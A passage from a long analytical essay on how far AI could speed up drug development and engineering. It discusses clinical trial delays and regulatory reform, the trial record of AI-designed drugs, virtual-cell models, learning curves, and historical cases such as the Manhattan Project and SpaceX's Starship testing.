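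Shorter trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compared blood cancers with solid tumours. According to Teslo's summary, about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. Patents explain much of this, because companies usually file for them before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so shorter trials probably don't explain the whole 112% difference.

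A bad surrogate can be worse than none. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. A later trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on placebo. When a reader raised this sort of worry, Teslo replied that it would be acceptable for some share of drugs to be less effective if investors produced many more drugs overall. That may be right when the failed drugs are merely useless, but it is harder to accept when they kill patients, as these heart drugs did.

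AI could help by searching old trials for markers that predict outcomes. But changing a marker that predicts death might not change the risk of death. To check whether it does, researchers need trials in which a treatment changed both, and no such trials exist for diseases that no drug has ever slowed.

### Covid-19 vaccines and the RECOVERY trial

Scientists at Moderna and the US government settled on the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. The first volunteer received it in March, and the FDA authorised it in December. On average, the early Covid-19 vaccines took seven months from the first trial to emergency authorisation, according to FDAnews' *Global Trends in R&D* (2021). For vaccines approved in the previous five years, the median had been nine years and four months.

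COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly for several reasons, few of which had to do with faster thinking in 2020. Researchers had spent years working on related coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines, so they already knew which protein to target and how. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could prepare for mass production during the trials. Volunteers were easy to find, companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed results as they came in.

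The disease was also spreading so fast that the trials didn't have to wait long for enough participants to catch it. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 43,000 people in a few months and had recorded 170 cases of Covid-19 by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group. An effect that large was hard to doubt. But even 43,000 people were too few to reveal a rare side effect, heart inflammation mainly in young men, which doctors noticed only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

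If an AI had designed the vaccine in two minutes, it would have saved two days out of 11 months. But the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, and a trial of a mediocre one would have needed many more cases to show that it worked. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have saved some of the months spent waiting for cases. Researchers didn't run these "challenge" studies until 2021, partly because of ethical debates and partly because they weren't scientifically ready, according to Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*.

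The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in British hospitals with Covid-19, began enrolling patients in March 2020 and had an important result in June. In a comparison of 6,425 patients, dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, lowered the death rate within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. Among patients on ventilators, the rate fell from 41.4% to 29.3%.

By the formula above, detecting an overall effect of that size takes roughly 900 deaths, so this was the kind of modest drug that is supposed to make trials slow. The trial was quick because it was simple. Hospitals across the country used the same plan, doctors filled in short forms, and the trial tested several treatments against the same comparison group. Amodei's explanation for slow trials is therefore incomplete, because good organisation can speed up even a trial of a modest drug. But RECOVERY also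 had wards full of patients with the same disease, an outcome that arrived within a month and a drug with well-known risks, and an osteoporosis trial would have none of these advantages.

### Australia, China and the United States

A company that wants to start a first human trial in Australia needs approval from an ethics committee but usually only has to notify the regulator. It submits the trial plan, a summary of what is known about the drug and the consent form, according to a Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) proposal to copy the system. According to HHS, trials there can begin within 70 days of the final plan. In informal interviews, industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

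In the United States, companies take an average of 380 days from asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting to submitting their application for a first trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object, which HHS considers comparable to China and Australia. Most of the delay occurs while companies prepare the application, and HHS attributes much of it to uncertainty about what the FDA wants. Companies fear that the agency will put their trial on hold, so they run months of unnecessary tests. For example, some submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps, even though the trial will be much shorter.

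China is the main reason American officials have started to worry. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes figures from Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, that China starts four times as many Phase I trials as the United States and finishes in 220 days a step that takes Americans 380. An agency official writes in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase I trials take nine months in China and up to two years in the United States. These numbers come from people arguing for reform, and the second comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a typical time against a maximum.

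Teslo sees China as a natural experiment in what faster trials can do. Chinese companies now account for more than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. This suggests that faster trials help, but China also put a great deal of public money into biotechnology over the same period, so the growth can't all be due to its trial rules. Some of the speed also comes from letting doctors start gene and cell therapy trials on their own initiative, which HHS notes involves trade-offs in oversight and quality control.

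The United States began to change its own rules in 2025 and 2026. HHS published its plan, Operation TrialBlazer, in June 2026. The FDA has since clarified which manufacturing data a first trial needs, and it expects this to save companies 6 to 12 months. It has also issued draft guidance on when one large trial plus supporting evidence can be enough for approval, and on testing several drugs within one trial, as RECOVERY did. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a pilot programme, launched in September, in which companies will prepare their applications together with outside research institutions and the FDA will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole application.

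HHS estimates that its reforms could halve the length of American trials, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Nobody can check this estimate yet, because the first applications under the pilot will not arrive until 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). Saving 12 months at the start would shorten a ten-year process by a tenth, so most of the estimated gain would have to come from later stages.

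Amodei and Teslo agree about much of this. In the interview with Patel, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could process them, and called for reforms based on the assumption that drugs will work better. He and Teslo disagree mainly about how much difference better drugs would make without such reforms.

### Baby KJ

KJ Muldoon, the baby with the one-off gene-editing therapy, was born in August 2024 with a rare genetic disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and often kills in infancy. Doctors and scientists in Philadelphia and elsewhere designed the therapy around his particular mutation, tested it in cells and animals, and gave him the first dose about six months after his birth. The FDA took about a week to approve its use. The therapy did not go through Phase I, II or III trials because it was for one patient who might have died without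 it.

The case shows how fast a treatment can reach a patient when the cause of the disease is known, the patient has little to lose and many companies and laboratories put other work aside. To treat another child with a different mutation, scientists would mainly need to change the short guide molecule that directs the editor to the right place in the genome, and most of the treatment could stay the same. But repeating the process is harder when regulators treat each version as a new product, because its makers then have to redo much of the testing and manufacturing work, which costs more than any ordinary hospital could pay for each patient.

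A change of rules can reduce this kind of obstacle. In November 2025, FDA leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, under which good results in a few consecutive patients could support approval of a bespoke therapy that acts on the known cause of a disease. Draft guidance from June 2026 would also let makers of gene and cell therapies reuse data from one product to support the next. But manufacturers would still have to make each child's treatment to a high standard, and factories designed for large batches are bad at producing single doses.

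### Which delays are physical?

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) proposes that regulators tie every major demand for evidence to the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. Laboratory comparisons can often resolve the uncertainty about a near copy of an existing biological drug, and a trial in patients then adds little. But nothing can replace a trial for a drug that acts on an untested mechanism in Alzheimer's disease. By this standard, waiting for a disease to respond or for harms to appear is a physical delay, while gaps between trials, contract negotiations and repeated tests are delays that people choose or at least tolerate.

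By a rough calculation, removing the chosen delays could make development six times as fast for a drug with a large effect that shows within six months. If Phase I took six months, recruitment for one large trial six, follow-up six and the regulator's review two, with no gaps between the steps, development would take 20 months instead of today's ten years. If the effect took three years to show, as with fractures, development would take 50 months, which is 2.4 times as fast as today. These assumptions are optimistic, but each has a precedent in the trials of 2020 or in the development of imatinib.

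A delay can be a choice and still be justified. Ethics committees exist because researchers have abused patients, and a society could reasonably prefer to wait another year for a drug in order to rule out a rarer harm. Whether a very capable AI could persuade institutions to choose differently is a separate question.

Better drugs would also shorten the physical part, by making effects larger and quicker to see, but not for every disease. A trial of whether a drug makes healthy 50-year-olds live longer would take decades if it had to wait for enough of them to die. A surrogate endpoint could shorten later trials, but only after someone had shown that changing it lengthens life, which might itself take many years.

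## What has AI changed in drug development so far?

Companies have been running human trials of molecules designed with AI since 2020. If better design were all that medicine lacked, these molecules should do much better than others. So far they have done better in the first stage, but it is hard to tell whether they have done better in later stages.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines which other molecules can attach to it. For decades, biologists usually found these shapes by purifying a protein, crystallizing it and firing X-rays at the crystals. Some proteins took years, and others never formed crystals. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most of the proteins. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid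 sequence and the sequences of related proteins. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, and many biologists now start with a prediction instead of trying to grow crystals.

Drug companies gained less, partly because they already had laboratory structures for many of the proteins that interested them most. The labour required for X-ray crystallography had already fallen a thousandfold without reversing Eroom's law. A protein's shape also doesn't show whether blocking it would help a patient. Even when chemists know that it would, AlphaFold 2 predicts a static structure with no drug attached, and many proteins change shape when a drug binds. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how small molecules fit, but a drug that fits must still reach the right organ without damaging the liver.

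Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into drugs. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not named a molecule for human trials by July, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Its chief executive, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, has postponed its target for first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Drug discovery often takes five years, so the lack of a trial is no sign of failure, but the company has moved at an ordinary pace even though it can predict a protein's shape in seconds.

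### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*. Among the drugs of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI, they found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. A later review, *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, gives the numbers behind their success rates. The table compares these rates with Chancellor's for the whole industry. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain a rate based on so few drugs is.

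| Stage | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Range | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 68–97% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 28.0% |

Even the low end of the Phase I range is well above the industry's rate. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI changed the Phase II rate. If AI had made no difference and each drug had the usual 28% chance, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least four of the ten succeeded. But the result is also compatible with AI having doubled the rate.

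Commentators have described the same 40% differently, depending on their baseline. Jayatunga and colleagues called it comparable to historical averages. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29% and counted it as an improvement.

Newer figures show a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at companies of the same size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes got through Phase I, a substantially higher share than for the others, but they did about as well as the others in Phase II. Too few had finished Phase III to analyse. This sample is also small, because IQVIA included only programmes in which it could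 verify the use of AI.

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference paper by Haque and Sai-Palm, gives a broader count. According to IntuitionLabs, it found that 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered trials by December 2025, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. That is fewer than the ten in the earlier count, presumably because people disagree about what makes a drug "AI-enabled".

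### Better molecules or safer choices?

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, gives the usual explanation for the pattern of high success in Phase I and ordinary success in Phase II. Success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, including its toxicity and how long it stays in the blood. Success in Phase II depends mostly on the target, because even a perfectly made molecule won't help patients if the protein it blocks doesn't drive their disease. We would expect this pattern if AI had improved the design of molecules faster than anyone's knowledge of disease. Roland's data fits this explanation, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule against a target that was already known.

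But the Phase I advantage may come partly from the choice of project, and that part would have appeared without AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* includes an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of project choice, researchers would need to compare AI-designed drugs with ordinary drugs against the same targets.

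Suppose the advantage is real, and AI raises Phase I success from 47.3% to 87.5% while the later rates stay the same. The share of drugs that get from Phase I to approval would then rise from 6.7% to 12.4%. That would nearly double the number of approvals, but companies would also have to run nearly twice as many Phase II and Phase III trials, which are the expensive ones. Approvals per Phase II trial would not change. Jayatunga's team, from the Boston Consulting Group, also concluded that the overall effect was positive but modest, according to ProMarket.

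### Rentosertib

The most closely watched AI-designed drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar and patients typically live three to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. Rentosertib therefore tests AI's understanding of disease as well as its ability to design molecules.

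*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China. Patients were randomly assigned to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. The main endpoint was safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo.

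The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from these intervals gives it a confidence interval from just below zero to about 245 ml, so it could be due to chance. This comparison also uses the dose with the best result of the three tested.

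IntuitionLabs also reports that only 67% of the high-dose group completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking an approved drug for the disease. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said the groups were small and larger studies would have to confirm the findings. The result is encouraging, and a target proposed by AI has got further than many sceptics would have guessed, but the trial doesn't yet show that the drug works.

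Phase III began in September 2026, when Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose. The plan is to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks, so none will finish before about September 2027.

AI did save time before the trials. Insilico Medicine says that its 22 drug candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months each to go from the start of the project to being ready for safety testing, which typically takes 2.5 to 4 years. Chemists made and tested only 60 to 200 molecules per project. If the company's figures are right, AI saves about two years, or roughly 15% of the whole path to a new drug if clinical development still takes ten years. Rentosertib's first Phase III dose came 15 months after its Phase IIa results were published, a gap about as long as Insilico takes to find a candidate.

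### Other successes and failures

No AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by the end of July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The arthritis drug baricitinib is a partial exception. In February 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. Like dexamethasone, it was an existing drug with known risks.

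The next approval may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the drug company Takeda, depending on what counts as AI. The project that produced it relied heavily on software for simulating the physics of how molecules bind. The pill succeeded in Phase III trials with nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). It also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

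This is a success for computer-aided design, though the existing pill had already shown that the target was a good one. Similarly, GB-0895, an AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma that entered Phase III in December 2025, acts on a protein that an approved drug already blocks, but it stays in the body long enough that patients need fewer injections.

When AI also chose the target, the results were sometimes worse. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target of BEN-2293, a cream for eczema. In a 28-day Phase IIa trial with 91 adults, the cream was safe but didn't relieve itching or inflammation any better than the comparison treatment. The company then laid off up to 180 people. Another company, Recursion, tested a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. The drug was also safe, but Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the trial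 produced little evidence that it worked. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

Some molecules failed even earlier. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year to design, compared with the typical four and a half. Its developer abandoned it after Phase I despite a good safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. AI-designed molecules may be safer on average, but they aren't reliably safe. The software company Schrödinger stopped developing a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after it killed two patients in Phase I.

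### Can a computer model replace the cell?

All of these drugs went through ordinary experiments on cells and animals. AI could save much more time if a computer model of a cell, sometimes called a "virtual cell", could predict the results of those experiments. Several groups have trained large models on the gene activity of millions of cells, hoping the models would learn general rules, much as language models do from text.

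In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven such AI models. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had boosted the activity of 100 genes in human leukaemia cells, one at a time, and then of 124 pairs of genes. The researchers gave the models the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had them predict the rest. Simply adding together the effects of the two single genes gave more accurate predictions than any of the models. In a second test, on genes whose effects the models had not been given, no model consistently beat a simple linear formula or even the average of the effects already measured.

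The sum can't be fully right, because it assumes that genes never interact. Biologists would most like to predict the interactions between genes, and the models had clearly not learned them. In the study, predictions improved when a model was trained on experiments that had altered genes, whereas data on undisturbed cells helped very little. This suggests that the models lacked the right data, which someone has to produce in a laboratory.

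Other groups have since tried this. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State, trained on data from over 100 million cells altered in experiments, and reported that it beat both earlier models and simple baselines. Its main task was easier in one respect, since it predicted how a change already tested in some cell types would affect another. Even so, the poor results of 2025 are no reason to think that virtual cells can't work.

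But even a perfect model of cells in a dish would only predict what happens in a dish. If the real cells have a predictive validity of 0.5, an exact simulation of them would too. The simulation would be much faster and cheaper, so companies could test millions more candidates, but Scannell and Bosley calculated that this helps less than using a more predictive test. To predict patients' responses better than the dish does, a model would have to learn from patient data.

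### A twofold, tenfold or sixtyfold speed-up

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much general-purpose AI, such as language models and the robots they direct, could speed up a whole research project. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very large. For example, one AI system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, which takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

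Hebenstreit and colleagues use the lower group to estimate that current AI can make both cognitive and physical work about twice as fast, and the upper group to estimate that future AI could make cognitive tasks 100 times as fast and physical tasks 25 times as fast. They apply these factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of the experimental months are biological waiting that nothing speeds up, such as the time tumours take to grow. The table shows how many months the project would take.

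| | Experiments at today's speed | Experiments 2× as fast | Experiments 25× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2× as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100× as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

With current AI, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If the thinking alone becomes 100 times as fast, the project goes three times as fast. Speeding up the experiments as well makes the project ten times as fast, and biological waiting then takes up 83% of the remaining time.

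The upper factors are weakly supported because they come from single tasks under good conditions, and some measure throughput rather than latency. One comes from an automated system that handled 16 chemical samples at once and ran 688 experiments in eight days, which doesn't make any single reaction 40 times as fast. The "cognitive" work also includes ethics approval and publication, where people mostly wait for other people. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, though each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. Thinking faster can't shorten that wait unless journals change how they work.

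Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how the upper factors would apply to projects they had led. These projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. Seven of the eight thought the factors were too high for carrying out experiments. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Seven also thought the factors were too high for generating hypotheses, as did all seven who answered about designing experiments. They found large speed-ups in paperwork more believable, and four of the eight thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible for preparing manuscripts.

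All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. This is a very small sample. The eight know more about laboratories than about future AI, so their doubts about blood samples deserve more weight than their doubts about hypotheses.

The estimates also assume that researchers keep using the same methods. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out the replacement of biological experiments with computation because its effects are so hard to predict. That is reasonable for a forecast of the next few years, but it means the tenfold speed-up isn't an upper limit. If computation replaced half of the biological waiting in their most optimistic case, the project would take 2.1 months, a 17-fold speed-up, and if it replaced all of the waiting, the project would take about 18 days, a 60-fold speed-up.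 The size of the speed-up depends almost entirely on how much experimental work computation can replace, and virtual cells are not yet good enough to provide much evidence about that.

The imaginary project also ends with a published paper. A drug would still have to go through its trials.

### What a much better reasoner would still lack

None of these systems is close to a superintelligence, so optimists can fairly reply that their record is a poor guide to what one could do. Companies have mostly used AI to produce better candidates faster, and the history of drug development suggests that a lack of candidates wasn't the main problem. A much better reasoner might choose better targets, notice which animal results to ignore, or work out from old trials which patients a failed drug had helped, but nobody has tested how much that would achieve.

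A superintelligence trying to predict whether a drug will work would have less to learn from than AlphaFold did, though. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures, and a protein's structure depends largely on its own sequence. Whether blocking a protein helps patients also depends on the rest of the body, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. Chancellor's ten years of records cover 10,954 programmes, many of which ended before anyone had properly tested whether the drug worked. A superintelligence would learn more from each result, and it could connect genetics, medical records and papers in ways that nobody has. But if a drug acts on a protein in a way that no earlier drug or natural mutation has, these sources may contain no evidence of the effect of taking it for ten years.

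A better reasoner would also have to wait for a drug's effects to appear in patients. Rentosertib's Phase III trial lasts 52 weeks per patient, partly because lungs scar slowly. A drug that visibly reversed the scarring within a month could have a much shorter trial, but any delayed harms would take just as long to appear.

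## What limits progress in engineering?

Unlike drug developers, engineers usually know the physical laws that govern their designs, and they can destroy prototypes in tests without needing approval from an ethics board. Better thinking should therefore help more in engineering than in medicine. But a design has little value until someone builds it, which also takes materials, factories and workers.

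### Los Alamos and the bomb factories

Mukunda illustrates the objection with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs. Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) shows that Los Alamos, the laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer and some of the world's best physicists designed the bombs, received only 4% of the project's nearly $2 billion, while about 80% went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. German physicists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to a bomb because it never started an industrial programme.

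The 4% shows that designing the bombs was much cheaper than making the material for them, but it doesn't show which was the bottleneck. A driver who has lost the car key can't go anywhere, even though the key costs far less than the car.

Dates are a better guide to the bottleneck than costs. Los Alamos had finished every part of the uranium bomb except the uranium by May 1945, but the plants did not finish supplying the uranium until late July, so material was clearly the bottleneck. For the plutonium bomb, design was a bottleneck too. In 1944, the physicists discovered that plutonium from the new reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simple design they had planned. They needed about a year to work out how to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives instead, and they finished at about the time that enough plutonium arrived for the first test. Finishing the bomb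 much sooner would have required both faster design work and more plutonium.

Good ideas could also make up for some of the missing uranium. In 1944, Oppenheimer proposed adding a plant to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the main plants. It cost less than 1% of the total and, by one estimate, brought the uranium bomb forward by about a week. Wellerstein mentions in a reply to a reader that, after the first test, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium bomb's material to make several bombs of the more efficient design used for plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would take time. Someone cleverer than Oppenheimer might have had both ideas sooner and got more bombs out of the same factories. But the country would still have had to build the factories, in a project that involved around 130,000 people.

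### What the Wright brothers tested

Mukunda's other example is the race to build the first aeroplane. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had 17 years' experience studying aerodynamics, $50,000 from the War Department and an engine of more than 50 horsepower, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In December 1903, his aircraft fell into the Potomac River on take-off. Nine days later, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower, after spending roughly $1,000 of their own money.

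The Wrights owed much of their success to cheap tests. Their early gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from the tables of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. To find out why, they mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a wheel, attached it to the handlebars of a bicycle and rode through the streets of Dayton, Ohio. The lift was again too low, but the conditions were hard to control, so the brothers built a wind tunnel, according to NASA. In October 1901, they cut between 100 and 200 small wings out of sheet steel, tested them quickly and chose about 30 for detailed study, according to NASA's account of the tunnel. By mid-December, they had discovered to their surprise that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The main error was in an 18th-century constant for air pressure that they had been using with the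 tables.

The brothers also reasoned well about what to test. Suppose a wing has five features, such as its length and curvature, and each feature can take six values. There are then 7,776 possible wings. In their detailed tests, the Wrights changed one feature at a time. By that method, someone would need only 26 models, one starting design and five variations on each feature, which is close to the number they studied. (The method works badly when the features interact, because the best curvature for a long wing may be wrong for a short one.)

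Langley had done tests too. In 1896, his unmanned models flew more than half a mile, but the full-sized machine he built on the same plan was too weak. In drug research terms, the models had low predictive validity. They also couldn't show how a pilot would control the aircraft, a skill the Wrights had practised in hundreds of glides.

So the Wrights' success doesn't clearly favour testing over thinking. A better reader of the literature might have noticed that the constant was wrong without using a wind tunnel, since Langley had published a value close to the right one ten years earlier. But that reader would have had to know which of several published values to trust, and a test was a cheap way to find out.

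### Learning curves

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who was not related to the brothers, showed that aircraft became cheaper in a regular way as a factory made more of them. If the first unit costs C1, the cost of unit number x is:

C(x) = C1 × x^(−b)

Every doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. That figure is common in industry, according to *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023), although the rate varies widely. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives the same 20% for solar panels. Ten doublings take a factory from its first unit to its 1,024th, and twenty take it to about its millionth.

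| Fall in cost per doubling | b | Cost after 10 doublings | Cost after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 35% of the first unit's | 12% |
| 20% | 0.322 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 0.515 | 2.8% | 0.08% |

If production causes these falls in cost, thinking cannot fully replace it. But Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) points out that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs may cause the rise in production. Better machine tools or materials from other industries can also lower a factory's costs, whatever its experience. These causes are usually hard to separate because total output tends to grow smoothly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that forecasts based on output are then nearly the same as forecasts based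 on the passage of time.

The Second World War made it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of time, because military needs determined how much the American government ordered. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity and data on the costs of more than 500 military products. Ford was making 400 of one type of armoured car a month in September 1943, then cut production sharply. The labour needed for each car kept falling, from roughly 1,200 hours at the start to about 600. Across all their data, Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend over time independent of experience. If we apply that split to a 20% learning curve, experience alone would lower costs by about 11% per doubling, and ten doublings would bring them down to 33% of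 their starting level instead of 11%.

Even the half associated with experience may not all come from workers getting better at their jobs. An early study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that America mass-produced during World War II, attributed most of the improvement to learning. A later study with better data found that most of it came from the shipyards acquiring more machinery. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate learning on the factory floor from research that a company does because it is producing more. Companies can also lose experience, and Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found signs of this in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner.

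Learning curves are a problem for designs that exist only on paper. Suppose a product's cumulative output has doubled ten times and its unit cost has fallen 20% with each doubling, so it now costs 11% of what its first unit did. An AI then invents a rival whose first unit costs half as much as the old product's first unit. That is still nearly five times what the old product costs now. If the rival has the same learning curve, its makers have to produce about 120 units before it becomes cheaper. A phone maker can do that easily, but an aircraft company could go bankrupt before it builds that many.

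A superintelligence might avoid some of this by foreseeing what people would have learned in the factory, so that the manufacturer starts further down the curve. This is plausible for mistakes that someone could have found in the drawings, such as a bolt that no spanner can reach, but less so for the behaviour of a new alloy or a worn machine, which nobody has measured. According to research that Lafond and colleagues cite, much technological progress happens before commercial production begins. But laboratories and prototypes contribute to that progress as well as thinking.

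### Blowing up rockets

SpaceX has developed Starship, a rocket it wants to make fully reusable, mainly by building and flying versions of it. The first full test flight, in April 2023, ended in an explosion. The company flew ten more by the end of 2025, and failures led to hundreds of design changes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first flight. On the next flight, which ended on 14 November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning spacecraft for the first time, as Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports, although the booster had to come down at sea.

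SpaceX said in a May 2026 filing that it had spent more than $15 billion on Starship so far, including about $3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). Its earlier rocket, Falcon 9, cost only about $400 million to develop, but it is much smaller, and SpaceX did not at first recover or reuse any of it.

NASA developed its own giant rocket, the Space Launch System, in almost the opposite way, with years of analysis and ground tests. It worked on its first flight, in November 2022, but by then NASA had spent over $20 billion on it, and it isn't reusable. So rocket engineers can replace many flight tests with analysis, at least for a fairly conventional design, but analysis by people is expensive. SpaceX chose to fly early because it could build test rockets cheaply and learn quickly from losing them. If AI made good analysis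 almost free, it would make sense to do more analysis and fewer flights.

Some flights would still be hard to avoid. Starship needs a heat shield that survives repeated re-entries, and nobody can reproduce a full-sized re-entry on the ground. SpaceX also has to learn to transfer extremely cold fuel between two spacecraft in orbit, which it had not yet attempted when it filed its report. Its factory is another constraint. Hans Koenigsmann, a former SpaceX vice president, told Reuters that every change to the rocket means a change to the factory, because the company built up production before finishing the rocket.

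As in clinical trials, some of the delay in testing is organizational rather than physical. At one manufacturer that the Lean Enterprise Institute describes, designers waited an average of 23 days for prototype parts, partly because technicians had to beg for time on the production floor. The designers wanted to see test results the same day they had an idea. Over ten rounds of testing, cutting the wait from 23 days to one would save 220 days, even if the designs were no better.

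### Certifying an airliner

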